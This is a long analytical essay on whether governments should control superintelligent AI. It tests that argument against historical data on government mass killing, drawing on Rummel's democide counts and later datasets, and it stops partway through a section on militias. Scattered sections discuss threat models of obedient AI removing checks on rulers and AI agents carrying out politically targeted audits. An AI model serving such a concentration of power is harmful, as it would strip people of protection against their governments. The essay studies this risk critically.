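# State control of superintelligent AI and the historical record of government atrocities

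## The question and the argument

Superintelligent AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, science and persuasion. It does not exist yet, though some people trying to build it think it is close. If it is built, someone will have to decide what it does. Governments are the obvious candidates, since they already command armies, police forces and nuclear weapons. They have also carried out most of the largest deliberate killings of modern times, and some people conclude from that record that no government should control such a technology. Others reply that powerful states keep one another in check, or that anyone else who might control it would be worse.

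In early 2026 the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over military use of Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as a contest over who sets the limits. In June *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposed state control. In October *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), called for it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that by November Meta's chief AI officer had written that "Superintelligence is arriving" and a member of Congress wanted to ban it.

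### What the terms mean

IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* sets out a widely cited test, under which a system is "superintelligent" only if it thinks far better than people do in "virtually all" the fields that matter. This excludes a chess program, which beats every human at only one thing. The test does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise judges risk by what a system can achieve and leaves aside whether its intelligence is "true".

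The number of such minds matters as much politically as their quality, because software copies easily. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pictures "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants, of whom a government might assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and gathering intelligence. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast, but they show why a state that acquired superintelligent AI would gain a second general staff, civil service and scientific establishment without recruiting any of them from its own population.

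In this report, state control means a government's power to decide what an AI system is for, who may use it and which orders it obeys. The Cairo Review divides this control into custody of the model, authority over its release, control of access and the final say over its use, and places outright seizure of a company at the far end of a long range. A private firm can therefore own a model that the state controls. The term applies whether the system answers to courts and a legislature or to a president alone.

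"Benevolent" is the slipperiest of the terms, because people use it for at least three things.

People who speak of good rulers often mean rulers with good intentions, who want their subjects to do well. Such rulers are fairly common, but a ruler with good intentions may still be a fanatic. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Doane discusses the remark that an AI aligned with Stalin would probably not bring about utopia. He concludes that an obedient AI solves nothing if a fanatic gives the orders, and that only some structural limit on decisions would help.

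At other times they mean that a government behaves well while checks on its power hold. A government that faces elections, courts and a free press treats most of its citizens decently most of the time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as how people enforce their goals on a government, which loses office if it strays too far from those goals. This good conduct is an achievement, but it is poor evidence of character, because a government that cares about people and one that only fears losing the next election will have much the same record of protecting them as long as elections continue.

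This argument concerns the third sense of benevolence, in which a government reliably protects the basic interests of people who have no power to punish it for failing to. Prisoners, stateless people and foreigners under occupation already lack that power. The worry is that superintelligent AI could put everyone else in the same position. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei has asked democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That demand is sensible when a government still answers to somebody. If AI frees the government from answering to anybody, compliance depends on benevolence in the third sense, and neither kind intentions nor a good record under supervision shows that a government has it.

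### The argument in numbered form

The case against state control runs as follows.

1. Governments have deliberately killed more people than any other kind of actor in modern times.
2. They did so because they held great power under weak checks.
3. Sole control of superintelligent AI would add to a government's power and remove checks on it.
4. Holding the technology would not supply goodwill.

The conclusion is that state control of superintelligent AI would not make governments benevolent and could make the worst cases worse. Two replies come up more than any others:

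5. Powerful states restrain one another.
6. Someone must control the technology, and other holders may be worse.

A short version of premises 1 to 3 circulates in online discussion of AI safety. It rests on a list of death tolls: 35 to 118 million for the Second World War, 40 to 80 million for the Mongol conquests, 14 to 80 million for Mao Zedong, 20 to 30 million for the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and 9 to 43 million for Stalin. On this view, governments were restrained in the past because they needed citizens to run the factories, fight the wars, grow the food and staff the bureaucracy, which gave people leverage even under authoritarian rule. AI police, managers, workers and soldiers would end that need, and people would lose their leverage.

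The list supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because it mixes war, famine and murder. The figure for the Second World War includes soldiers who died in battle, some of them while fighting to stop Germany and Japan. Mao's figure includes the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and Stalin's includes the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Historians disagree about how far each famine was deliberate. The Mongol conquests are not modern, and the Taiping Rebellion was a civil war that rebels started. The ranges are also very wide, with the top figure for Mao nearly six times the bottom one. Premise 1 needs a count of only the unarmed people whom government agents killed on purpose. This is roughly what the political scientist Rudolph Rummel called "democide", which he set out to total for the twentieth century. The premise may well hold under such a count, but the forum list cannot establish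 it.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, and the argument depends on it more than on the death totals. Governments might have killed the most people because they are especially prone to killing, or because for most of modern history nobody else had the means. The totals are consistent with both explanations. Premise 2 is the second explanation, with great power under weak checks as the cause. If that is right, a company or private person who gained such power would pose the same danger, which makes the argument hard to use against governments in particular. Doane offers some support for the causal claim by pointing out that Stalin, Hitler and Mao each dismantled the structures through which people could push back against decisions. But these three cases are well known because they ended in mass death, and a proper test would also have to include rulers who faced weak checks and did not kill.

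Premise 3 moves the argument from history to prediction. Amodei's country of geniuses illustrates the gain in power, and several writers have made similar arguments about the other part, the loss of checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even dictators now have to rely on other people, but would no longer have to if AI aligned with their commands performed the key functions of the state and totally loyal machines served as the army and police. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two restraints on governments that AI would weaken: the need to avoid antagonising their own security forces and the possibility of revolt. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has already dramatically reduced the money and labour needed for surveillance at scale. This supports the predicted direction of change, but it concerns today's systems and leaves open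 whether a future ruler could do without people altogether.

The word "sole" in premise 3 also covers two different situations. It can mean that only one state has superintelligent AI, or that only one person or faction inside the state commands it, with no control by the legislature or courts. The worst cases combine the two, but either can occur alone. A state could lead the world in AI while its courts firmly controlled the system, and a dictator could have undivided command of an AI no better than his neighbours'.

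Premise 4 is only that a tool does not change its owner's aims, which does not require anyone to be malicious. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a pseudonymous post from an AI safety forum, goes further. It claims that a government with an accurate understanding of AI would use it to enforce its own superiority, and that there are "no eudaimonia-interested governments on Earth" (eudaimonia means human flourishing). The post mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, and it judges the general public the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) proposes a mechanism. States will demand AI that serves their own interests, and those that do not put accumulating power first will lose influence to those that do. This is a good reason to expect that the state that builds superintelligence first will not be the most benign. It is weaker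 evidence of what that state would do afterwards, because a government with no rivals left would no longer face the competition that drove it to seek power.

The conclusion is modest, since it says only that state control "could" make the worst cases worse, but it needs more support than the observation that power would be concentrated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly holds that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The argument examined here relies on history for the harm (premise 2) and on automation for the failure of correction (premise 3). If either premise fails, the argument supports only a general unease about big government.

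### Obedience and values

The argument assumes an AI that does what its controller tells it to do, a property researchers call intent alignment. They distinguish such an AI from one that acts on its own values and may refuse orders that conflict with them. Whether an obedient AI does good or harm depends on its orders, so the record of the people giving them is directly relevant. An AI with decent values of its own might refuse to help with a massacre, so the history of government killing would be a much weaker guide to its behavior. For an AI of this kind, we would want to know who chose its values and whether anyone could correct them if they turned out badly.

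The argument about state control assumes that engineers have already learned to control a superintelligence. Bengio wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to make an AI of human level or above behave as its developers intend. He treats the abuse of a working system as a separate problem, because even if someone found a way to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack the political institutions to ensure that "no single human, no single corporation and no single government" could turn it against the common good. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, finds seven speakers who follow much the same path, which does not require the AI to malfunction: from concentrated AI through surveillance and subjugation to authoritarian control that could prove permanent.

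In practice the distinction between the two kinds of AI is blurry. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a 2026 forum post, imagines that AI agents have replaced the staff of the US tax agency and that its leaders order audits of their political enemies. An agent with good values might still comply, because it sees only one file and cannot know why that person was chosen. A human official might learn the reason from the news. Good values in each agent would therefore not be enough if the agents could not see the combined effect of their work.

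Amodei expects trained soldiers to be more likely than a drone army to object to an unlawful order. He proposes a middle ground between obedience and independence, in which autonomous weapons would answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. The weapons would still obey, but they would put the law ahead of the person giving the order. Whether that is a safeguard depends on who can change the law and how quickly.

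### The two replies

Reply 5 is an objection to the word "sole". If several states had comparable AI, each would have something to fear from the others, and none could do entirely as it liked. This depends on a condition that Bengio describes in a passage mostly about bargaining between humans and machines. He says that deals, including deals between countries, work only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. Superintelligent AI might remove that condition. Amodei suggests that a nation with powerful AI, facing a rival three years behind, could resemble Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If the gap were anything like that, mutual restraint would end as soon as one state pulled ahead. A second difficulty, unrelated to AI, is that rivals have a much weaker interest in stopping a state from killing its own people than in stopping it from attacking them.

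Someone who makes Reply 6 can accept all four premises but argue that they settle nothing, because the choice is between possible holders and governments might be the least bad. Ackerman thinks a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left with oligarchs. Amodei, who runs an AI company, ranks such companies as "the next tier of risk" directly after his warning about authoritarian governments, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Elsewhere he notes that the East India Company became somewhat like a state, and he doubts that either governments or companies can safely be entrusted fully with AI. His warning about companies runs against his interests, which is a reason to take it seriously, but his doubts about governments are more convenient for him. Spreading the technology widely does not solve the problem either, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* finds that neither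 concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe.

People who prefer governments to companies usually appeal to democracy. Bengio asks whether company chiefs or elected governments should decide when a model is too dangerous to release openly, and thinks the answer is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. The argument is persuasive, but it only supports letting elected governments set the rules for the technology, which is a much smaller power than commanding it.

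Reply 6 also assumes that there will be a superintelligent AI to control. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, rejects this assumption and wants governments to ban superintelligence outright. Governments would still have to enforce the ban against companies and one another. But their task would be to stop anyone from building a superintelligent AI, including their own armies and intelligence services, and a government with a bad record can do that without ever controlling such a system.

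## How many people governments have killed

Rummel's *Death by Government* (1994) is the best-known attempt to count only the unarmed people whom governments killed on purpose. It summarizes eight years of almost daily reading about mass murder. Rummel did the work to test a theory that democracies are inherently nonviolent, and he came away convinced that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". Such a strong thesis is a reason to look closely at how he counted, though his count could still be accurate.

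### Rummel's total

R. J. Rummel defines democide as the intentional killing of an unarmed or disarmed person by government agents acting in their official capacity and following government policy or high-level orders. The definition includes deaths in prisons and labor camps run with reckless disregard for life, deaths from the indiscriminate bombing of cities, and deaths from famines that the authorities knowingly made worse. It excludes soldiers who die in battle, executions for ordinary capital crimes, and civilians who die when an army attacks a military target. Rebels and warlords count as governments wherever they rule territory.

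Rummel combined almost 8,200 of other people's estimates, from over a thousand sources, rather than counting bodies or working through archives himself. For each regime he divided the killing into parts, such as executions, camp deaths and disappearances, and looked for the lowest and highest published figures for each part, deliberately drawing on both friends and enemies of the government. He then added up the lows and the highs separately, reasoning that the true total could hardly fall outside those two sums. He picked a "prudent" figure between them, guided by the specialists he had read.

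Suppose one set of sources puts a year's camp deaths between 1 million and 4.6 million, with a best guess of 2 million, and another puts them between 850,000 and 3.5 million, with a best guess of 2.5 million. Under his rules, the combined range runs from the lowest low (850,000) to the highest high (4.6 million), and the combined best guess is normally the average of the two, 2.25 million.

For communist China, this procedure gave a most likely figure of 35,236,000 within a seventeenfold range, from 5,999,000 to 102,671,000. Rummel kept all the digits so that readers could trace each sum back to its parts, but he called his figures "fundamentally nothing short of wrong" and said he would be amazed if later research came within 10 percent of them.

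Rummel's middle estimates were 169 million deaths for 1900 to 1987 and, later, 174 million for the whole century. He then raised the total twice within a few weeks, in two emails published together as Rummel (2005), *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*. The first added 38 million for the famine of 1958 to 1962 under Mao, which he had previously left out. The second added 50 million for European colonies, where his earlier figure had been 870,000. *20th Century Democide*, his summary page for the whole project, gives the new total as 262 million.

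The table shows how the total depends on the two additions. The last column uses his figures for the three worst dictators: 42.7 million deaths for Stalin, 37.8 million for Mao without the famine, and 20.9 million for Hitler.

| What the total includes | Deaths, 1900–1999 | Share under Stalin, Mao and Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 174 million | 58% |
| Mao's famine only | 212 million | 66% |
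| Colonies only | 224 million | 45% |
| Both additions | 262 million | 53% |

A third of the final total comes from two late revisions, and the colonial one is much rougher than the other. About 10 million of the 50 million is for King Leopold's Congo Free State, for which Rummel could cite other people's estimates. The remaining 40 million is his own extrapolation to the rest of colonial Africa and Asia, without the kind of detailed tables that support his older figures. He may have been right that his earlier figure of 870,000 was far too low, but that does not show that 50 million is about right.

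The three dictators account for more than half of the total in most versions. Without them and the two additions, about 73 million deaths remain, still around twice his count of soldiers who died in battle. The case for premise 1 therefore does not rest on three unusually murderous men.

The estimate of 39.5 million deaths in Soviet concentration and labor camps, nearly a quarter of the original 174 million, also deserves caution. Rummel published his book on Soviet killing in 1990, before the Soviet archives had opened to most researchers.

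The definition does at least separate murdered civilians from soldiers, whom the usual death toll for the Second World War counts together. The first chapter of *Death By Government* attributes about 15 million deaths to battle and military action and most of the rest to democide, with about 20 million people killed by the Nazis and 13 million by Stalin during the war years. It also attributes hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths to indiscriminate bombing by the Allies.

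### Are the figures too high?

Barbara Harff, a political scientist who built one of the standard datasets on genocide, criticized the book in a 1996 review. She complained that the numbers Rummel chose were almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". She also thought his concept was so broad that his totals were bound to exceed anyone else's, and that narrower categories would have been more useful to other researchers.

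Twenty years later she was more sympathetic. Few killers keep honest records, colonial officials often did not record births and deaths, and no one comparing 190 countries can satisfy every specialist. She now thinks the best anyone can do is report a range and seek advice about missing cases. She also came to accept the broad definition. Counted as genocide, the Holocaust had about 5.5 million victims, whom the Nazis killed for belonging to an ethnic, racial, religious or national group. Democide also includes the Soviet prisoners of war whom the Nazis systematically starved and the people they killed for their politics, all of whom a strict definition of genocide leaves out.

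Her defence works better for the definition than for the arithmetic. If Rummel's errors were random, many of them would cancel out across hundreds of entries, but if most are overestimates, they accumulate in the total no matter how many entries there are.

Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, tested this on communist Yugoslavia. He found that the estimates came largely from hearsay and from unscholarly claims by highly biased authors, and that these sources had influenced the middle figures Rummel used in his statistics. Rummel says in his preface that he used partisan sources on purpose, to find the extremes. That is a reasonable way to set the outer limits of a range but a poor way to find the middle, since an inflated claim can raise the average even when nobody believes it. When Rummel objected to the article, Dulić (2004), in *A Reply to Rummel*, complained that Rummel had avoided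 the central issue of source criticism. Yugoslavia under Tito contributes only about 1.1 million deaths, well under 1 percent of the total, so correcting it would change almost nothing. But Rummel used the same method everywhere else, which should worry anyone who quotes the total.

Careful scholars have reached very different death tolls for Cambodia. Rummel estimated that the Khmer Rouge killed between 600,000 and 3 million people from 1975 to 1979, and probably 2 million. Harff at first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million, but lowered her figures after she found a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. She had also grown wary of some of the scholars she and Rummel had relied on, because they had seemed to her to be apologists for the regime early in their careers.

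Rummel also gives an even larger figure for Cambodia, 3.2 million, but it covers 1967 to 1987 and several successive governments, so it is not comparable to the CIA's figure.

Cambodia had about 7 million people. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly one in six of them by the CIA's estimate, and more than one in four by Rummel's middle estimate. Rummel's lowest estimate is about one in twelve. These estimates are too uncertain for fine comparisons between regimes, but any of them would make the Khmer Rouge one of the deadliest governments on record.

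### Whether a famine counts

The argument over the 38 million deaths from Mao's famine is mostly about intent. For years Rummel refused to count them as murder. Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005) reprints his explanation. As he had understood it, local officials exaggerated their harvests because they feared the consequences of missing their quotas, so the leadership believed there was food to spare and exported it. When a team from Beijing reported mass starvation, the government stopped exporting food and began to import it. Mao's policies had caused the famine, but Rummel thought it sloppy to call the deaths murder because Mao had been misled.

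Rummel changed his mind about leaving out the famine after reading a biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. It convinced him that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning, had not cared, and had tried to take even more food from the peasants until a meeting of 7,000 senior party members overruled him. "They were right and I was wrong," Rummel wrote of the scholars who had counted the famine all along. He also used the biography's figure of 38 million deaths instead of his own estimate of 27 million. With his own estimate, the world total would have been 251 million.

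That judgment relies heavily on one book, but what Mao knew may matter less than Rummel supposed. Bet On It's *Mao's Great Famine and Depraved Indifference* argues that Mao was guilty even if his subordinates lied to him, because he had a policy of punishing anyone who brought bad news. The post applies the legal idea of depraved indifference, under which conduct that shows no regard for human life can be as blameworthy as intentional killing. Rummel's definition had always covered reckless disregard for life as well as plans to kill.

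Harff explains that Rummel infers intent from outcomes, so that any government action that leads inevitably to death is probably democide. This inference works well for massacres. Soldiers who repeatedly attack the same group mean to do it, and Harff uses much the same test for genocide. The inference is less reliable for famines, because a bad farm policy can kill enormous numbers of people whom nobody wanted dead.

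Premise 1 is about deliberate killing, so the cautious way to test it is to leave out the disputed famine. The famine is still relevant to whether rulers are benevolent, because a ruler who doesn't try to find out whether his people are starving is plainly not benevolent in the sense this argument needs. Some people would also leave out the 5 million deaths that Rummel counts for the famine in Soviet Ukraine. That would reduce the original total to about 169 million, which would not weaken the premise.

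### Narrower counts

A more serious problem for premise 1 is that Rummel counted only killings by governments, or by rebels who acted as governments, so his data cannot show that governments killed more people than everyone else did. That comparison also requires counts of killings by others.

*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 201 episodes of targeted mass killing from 1946 to 2017. An episode counts if an organised armed force, either a state or a rebel group, directly kills at least 25 noncombatants in a year, singles out a political, ethnic or religious group, and intends to destroy that group or make its members fear for the group's survival. The paper classes 85 of the episodes as genocide or politicide (the killing of a group for its politics) because the killers caused at least 1,000 deaths and had either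 announced their intention or made organised preparations.

These rules exclude much of what Rummel included. Deaths from hunger do not count as direct killing. The dataset also leaves out two periods of the Angolan civil war that an older dataset treats as genocide, because most civilian deaths were from disease and starvation and both armies were as likely to kill their own supporters as anyone else's. A village destroyed for military reasons may therefore count as democide for Rummel but not appear in this dataset.

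Butcher and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 84 million civilians have died in genocides and mass killings since 1900, compared with roughly 36 million combatants in wars and just under 250,000 people in terrorist incidents. The 84 million figure is less than a third of Rummel's final total, but more than 300 times the figure for terrorism, the kind of killing people most readily associate with private groups.

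*Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae, 2025) reports that state forces have killed 976,843 civilians in internal conflicts and rebels have killed 528,995. Its data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records deaths in armed conflict. By this count, state forces committed about 65 percent of these killings. The state's true share may be higher, because governments sometimes have friendly militias kill civilians for them, and those deaths are harder to attribute to the state.

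Chae gives the period as 1946 to 2022, but the figures almost certainly cover a shorter one. Uppsala's series on deliberate attacks on civilians begins in 1989, and the Khmer Rouge alone killed more people than the total given for all states, even by the CIA's low estimate. The comparison is therefore best treated as covering recent decades. A single event on the scale of the 1994 Rwandan genocide can also greatly change totals of this size.

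The Uppsala figures support premise 1, but by a smaller margin than Rummel's. Rebels have done about a third of the deliberate killing of civilians in recent civil wars. The enormous gap between governments and everyone else comes mostly from earlier in the twentieth century, when Stalin, Hitler and Mao had almost complete control of large countries.

### From totals to a yearly risk

The Targeted Mass Killing data allow a rough estimate of how often governments turn to mass killing, which is hard to judge from death totals. The data include 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017. There were around 150 independent states on average over those 72 years, or about 10,800 state-years, so a new episode began about 1.9 times in every 100 state-years.

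This figure is an upper bound on how often states began this kind of killing, because rebels carried out some of the episodes. A country can also have several episodes at once, and a killer who stops for a full year and then resumes is counted as beginning a new one. The figure is not an upper bound on state killing in general, because the dataset leaves out famines and killing that does not single out a group.

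If every state ran the same 1.86 percent risk every year, a state's chance of at least one episode in fifty years would be about 61 percent (1 − (1 − 0.0186)^50). The same calculation for the 85 episodes at the level of genocide or politicide gives about 33 percent.

The 61 percent figure is not a forecast for any particular country, because the risk is much higher in some countries than in others, and higher in wartime than in peace. If a tenth of states had a yearly risk of 15 percent and the rest had a risk of 0.4 percent, the average would still be about 1.9 percent. But over fifty years nearly all of the dangerous states would have an episode and only 18 percent of the others would, so about 26 percent of all states would have at least one, rather than 61 percent. Conditions also change over time. Butcher and colleagues found that the number of ongoing episodes peaked in 1992, fell,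 and rose again after 2011.

Rummel's data give a rough idea of how many regimes commit democide. *Statistics of Democide*, the technical companion to his main book, lists 432 state regimes, of which 141, about a third, committed democide. Many of these killed far fewer people than Stalin or Mao did. Rummel found no democide by the other two thirds. Some of them may have successfully hidden it, but the known record suggests that most governments do not commit democide.

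How long a regime lasts still matters, even though the constant rate is unrealistic. Rummel found that the average regime between 1900 and 1987 lasted about 17.5 years. At the constant rate, a regime of that length would have a 28 percent chance of at least one episode, and one that lasted a century would have an 85 percent chance. The exact figures are unreliable, but any yearly risk that stays above some minimum will add up over a long enough period. Duration also affects how many people die once the killing has begun. The Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years and the Nazis for twelve, and foreign armies ended both regimes.

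Some people fear that superintelligent AI would let a government stay in power indefinitely. Over such a long time, even a small yearly risk of mass killing could become a large total risk. But a government that nobody could threaten might face fewer of the wars and revolts in which mass killing often happens, which might lower its yearly risk. We can't tell from historical rates which effect would be larger, because those rates come from governments that could fall.

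### Who had the means to kill

Premise 1 holds up reasonably well. In every count here, governments have killed more people than anyone else, and by a very large margin if the count goes back to 1900. It is much harder to say what this shows about governments.

Large totals partly reflect large populations. Rummel originally estimated that communist China killed about 0.12 percent of its people a year, the Soviet Union 0.42 percent, and the Khmer Rouge more than 8 percent. Cambodia ranks much lower by total killed only because its population was so small.

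Governments also had most of the soldiers, police, prisons, transport and control over food needed to kill millions of people. Rebels account for a third of the Uppsala deaths, usually with far fewer weapons than the armies they fight. This is some reason to think that equipment explains a good part of why governments have killed more people than everyone else.

Rummel's definition also makes the comparison harder. He attributes almost 3.5 million deaths to Mao's communists before 1949, when they were rebels who governed only parts of China. He counts these as government killings because the rebels ruled the places where they killed. By that rule, any private group powerful enough to kill on a great scale is likely to count as a government, so the finding that governments do most of the killing is partly true by definition.

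A fairer test would compare holders of power who had similar means but different limits on how they could use those means. The totals don't allow that comparison because they combine regimes that answered to courts and voters with regimes that answered to nobody.

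## Which governments kill, and when

Comparing governments comes closer to that test. If premise 2 is right, most of the killing should happen under rulers who can use soldiers and police without a legislature, court or rival faction able to block them.

Rummel was sure that power causes governments to kill, and he meant his slogan, that power kills and absolute power kills absolutely, as a claim about causes. *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (Rummel 1995) places regimes on a scale from democratic to totalitarian and reports that a regime's position on it explains democide, or murder by government, better than any other factor. Involvement in war or rebellion comes second. It finds that ethnic and religious diversity, economic development, education and culture do not account for the killing. Rummel's reason, given in *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, is that elites who can command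 everything and act arbitrarily are the most likely to kill.

Rummel tested this thesis empirically in *Statistics of Democide*, although Harff writes that, as far as she knows, he never reported such a test. He built an indicator of each regime's total power and checked which other measures rose and fell with it. His measures of democide formed a single cluster with total power at the centre, and he then ran regressions on the same data.

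A better objection is that the test relies on his own death estimates. If his partisan sources exaggerate the crimes of dictatorships more than those of democracies, the link between power and killing will look stronger than it is. But the exaggeration would have to be very large to create the whole pattern.

### Whether power is the cause

Harff thinks Rummel was partly right but treated a tendency as a law. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds, and she considers Uzbekistan a similar case. But Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when its government authorized military squads to track down and execute members and suspected supporters of the JVP, a party whose rebellion threatened to overthrow the state. The squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. Harff concludes that a regime's power is "a permissive condition,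 not a root cause" of mass violence.

A permissive condition must be present for a government to commit atrocities, but it doesn't explain why some governments commit them and others under the same condition do not.

Saudi Arabia shows that weak checks are not enough to produce mass killing. This refutes Rummel's slogan read literally, but not premise 2, which requires only that weak checks be an important part of the cause. Sri Lanka is a harder case for the premise because it suggests that mass killing can happen even without weak checks. But although Sri Lanka clearly had elections, it may not have had anyone who could stop the squads.

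In 1998 the CIA commissioned Harff to look for warning signs of genocide. In the results, published in 2003, she reported six significant factors, one of which was the type of regime. When other risk factors were present, a state failure (a breakdown of authority, as in a civil war) was three and a half times more likely to lead to genocide or politicide under an autocracy than under a democracy. The risk was also especially high under regimes based on an ethnic minority and regimes whose ideology excluded some of their own people. Harff adds that the greatest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, came from attempts to rebuild society to fit an ideology.

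Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, disagrees more with Rummel, arguing that openings in a country's politics, such as those a civil war creates, predict genocide and politicide better than concentrated power does. Civil war was his most consistent predictor. Part of this disagreement is about timing. A dictator may hold the same power for thirty years, so his power cannot explain why the killing began in the twenty-sixth year. But Krain also finds that these openings best explain how severe the killing becomes, which is a real challenge to Rummel's thesis about power.

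### Elections and vetoes

A country can let its citizens vote without giving anyone the power to block its president. Most studies combine voting and checks on the president in a single democracy score, which makes it hard to tell which of them protects people.

*Rulers as Mass Murderers* (Gates and Aydin, 2006) compares how political participation, the openness of executive office to outsiders, and constraints on the executive relate to mass killing. It measures constraints by counting veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a government needs to change policy. It takes its data on mass killings from Harff's and Rummel's lists and uses a random-effects logit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows for lasting differences between countries. Rulers who faced more constraints were less likely to kill civilians. Neither participation nor the openness of executive office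 was associated with mass killing.

This study is about as direct a test of premise 2 as the literature offers, and its result supports the premise. The result also makes Sri Lanka less puzzling, because an elected government can still face little resistance when it sends out death squads. However, the study is only a conference paper, and orders to kill do not usually go through a formal vote, so a count of formal vetoes may miss the officers and officials who matter most.

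*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) covers 163 episodes in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998. It defines mass killing broadly, as the killing of substantial numbers of defenceless people outside military action against an enemy's forces. The paper divides each country's history into decades, about 17 percent of which contained an episode.

Easterly and colleagues measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. After accounting for income, they found no steady decline in mass killing as countries moved up the scale. Only countries that scored 10 throughout a decade were clearly safer, with a probability of mass killing about 11 percentage points lower, or roughly two thirds below the average. They caution that finding no evidence of an effect lower down the scale does not show that there is none.

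The index awards points for executive constraints as well as for competitive elections and open recruitment, so a country cannot score 10 unless its leaders face strong constraints. The result therefore fits what Gates and Aydin found, but it cannot confirm that the constraints, rather than the elections or open recruitment, were the cause.

Easterly and colleagues find that mass killing is also related to income, and is most likely at intermediate levels. Richer societies may value life more highly, but they also have the technology and organization to kill more easily. Among the least democratic quarter of the sample, 28 percent of the poorest country-decades contained a mass killing, compared with 11 percent of the richest. Among country-decades in the top quarter for both income and democracy, the figure was 4 percent. Rich autocracies have thus had mass killings less often than poor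 ones, but nearly three times as often as rich democracies.

The contrast in deaths is far greater. The most democratic quarter of the sample accounts for only 0.1 percent of the victims. This comparison depends heavily on five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Germany, which account for 71 percent of the deaths. The sample also leaves out Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Rwanda in 1994, for lack of data on income or democracy, but leaving them out does not make autocracies look worse.

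### What a larger army does

Earlier studies had inconsistent results on whether governments with stronger armies kill more, which we would expect them to do if having the means were enough to make them kill. Colaresi and Carey (2008), in *To Kill or to Protect*, suggest that the results conflict because a state needs armed forces to protect its people but can also use them to kill some of those people.

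Two hypothetical states each face a revolt and recruit 50,000 more soldiers. In the first, the president needs the legislature's consent to deploy them at home, and the courts can try officers for murder. Most of the new soldiers guard roads and towns, and civilians are safer. In the second, the president answers to nobody and regards one region as disloyal. The new soldiers let him attack it. A study that averaged the two states might find that army size makes no difference to civilians' safety, because the two large effects would offset each other.

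Colaresi and Carey examined state failures and found that the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide depended on executive constraints.

Chae puts numbers on a similar pattern, using 60 governments that fought 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. For each conflict and year, he recorded whether government forces deliberately killed at least 25 civilians, a much lower threshold than genocide. Military capacity, which he measures from troop numbers and spending, had no clear effect by itself. It did once he allowed the effect to vary with the type of regime. An increase of one standard deviation changed the probability of such killing as follows:

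| Type of regime | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Full dictatorship | +28 percentage points |
| Halfway between dictatorship and democracy | +10 percentage points |
| Full democracy | −9 percentage points |

In Chae's main model, the effect of military capacity on the log-odds of killing is 16.2 − 21.8*D*, where *D* is the democracy score, from 0 for a full dictatorship to 1 for a full democracy. The effect reaches zero when *D* is about 0.74, so on these estimates a stronger army makes civilians safer only in countries that are most of the way to full democracy. The margins of error are wide, so the exact turning point is uncertain, but the estimated effect differs greatly between full dictatorships and full democracies.

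Chae finds that greater military capacity is associated with more killing of ethnic groups excluded from political power under all types of regime, including democracies. He contrasts Somalia in 2008 with Sri Lanka in 2009. Somalia's weak transitional government was losing its capital, and its troops shelled homes and shops indiscriminately. Sri Lanka spent about $151,000 per soldier, compared with Somalia's $2,000, and its army had far less reason to be desperate. Yet over two days in May 2009, its shelling near a designated no-fire zone killed or wounded 430 civilians from the Tamil minority, whose deaths did the government little political harm.

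How a government organizes its forces may matter as well as their size. *The Differentiation of Security Forces and the Onset of Genocidal Violence* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2016) examines years of state failure from 1971 to 2003 and finds that states with a larger number of independent military and paramilitary organizations had a lower risk of genocide. Including this factor also improved forecasts. One plausible reason is that a ruler who wants a massacre then needs several commanders to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or get in the way.

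### Weak states and their militias

*The Role of State-Sponsored Militias in Genocide* (Ahram, 2014) shows that a state can kill on a great scale without being strong or having an obedient army. Strong autocracies tend to kill through their own bureaucracies, as Nazi Germany did in its death camps, while weak states recruit armed civilians. Ahram thinks most genocides since the Second World War have been closer to the weak-state pattern.

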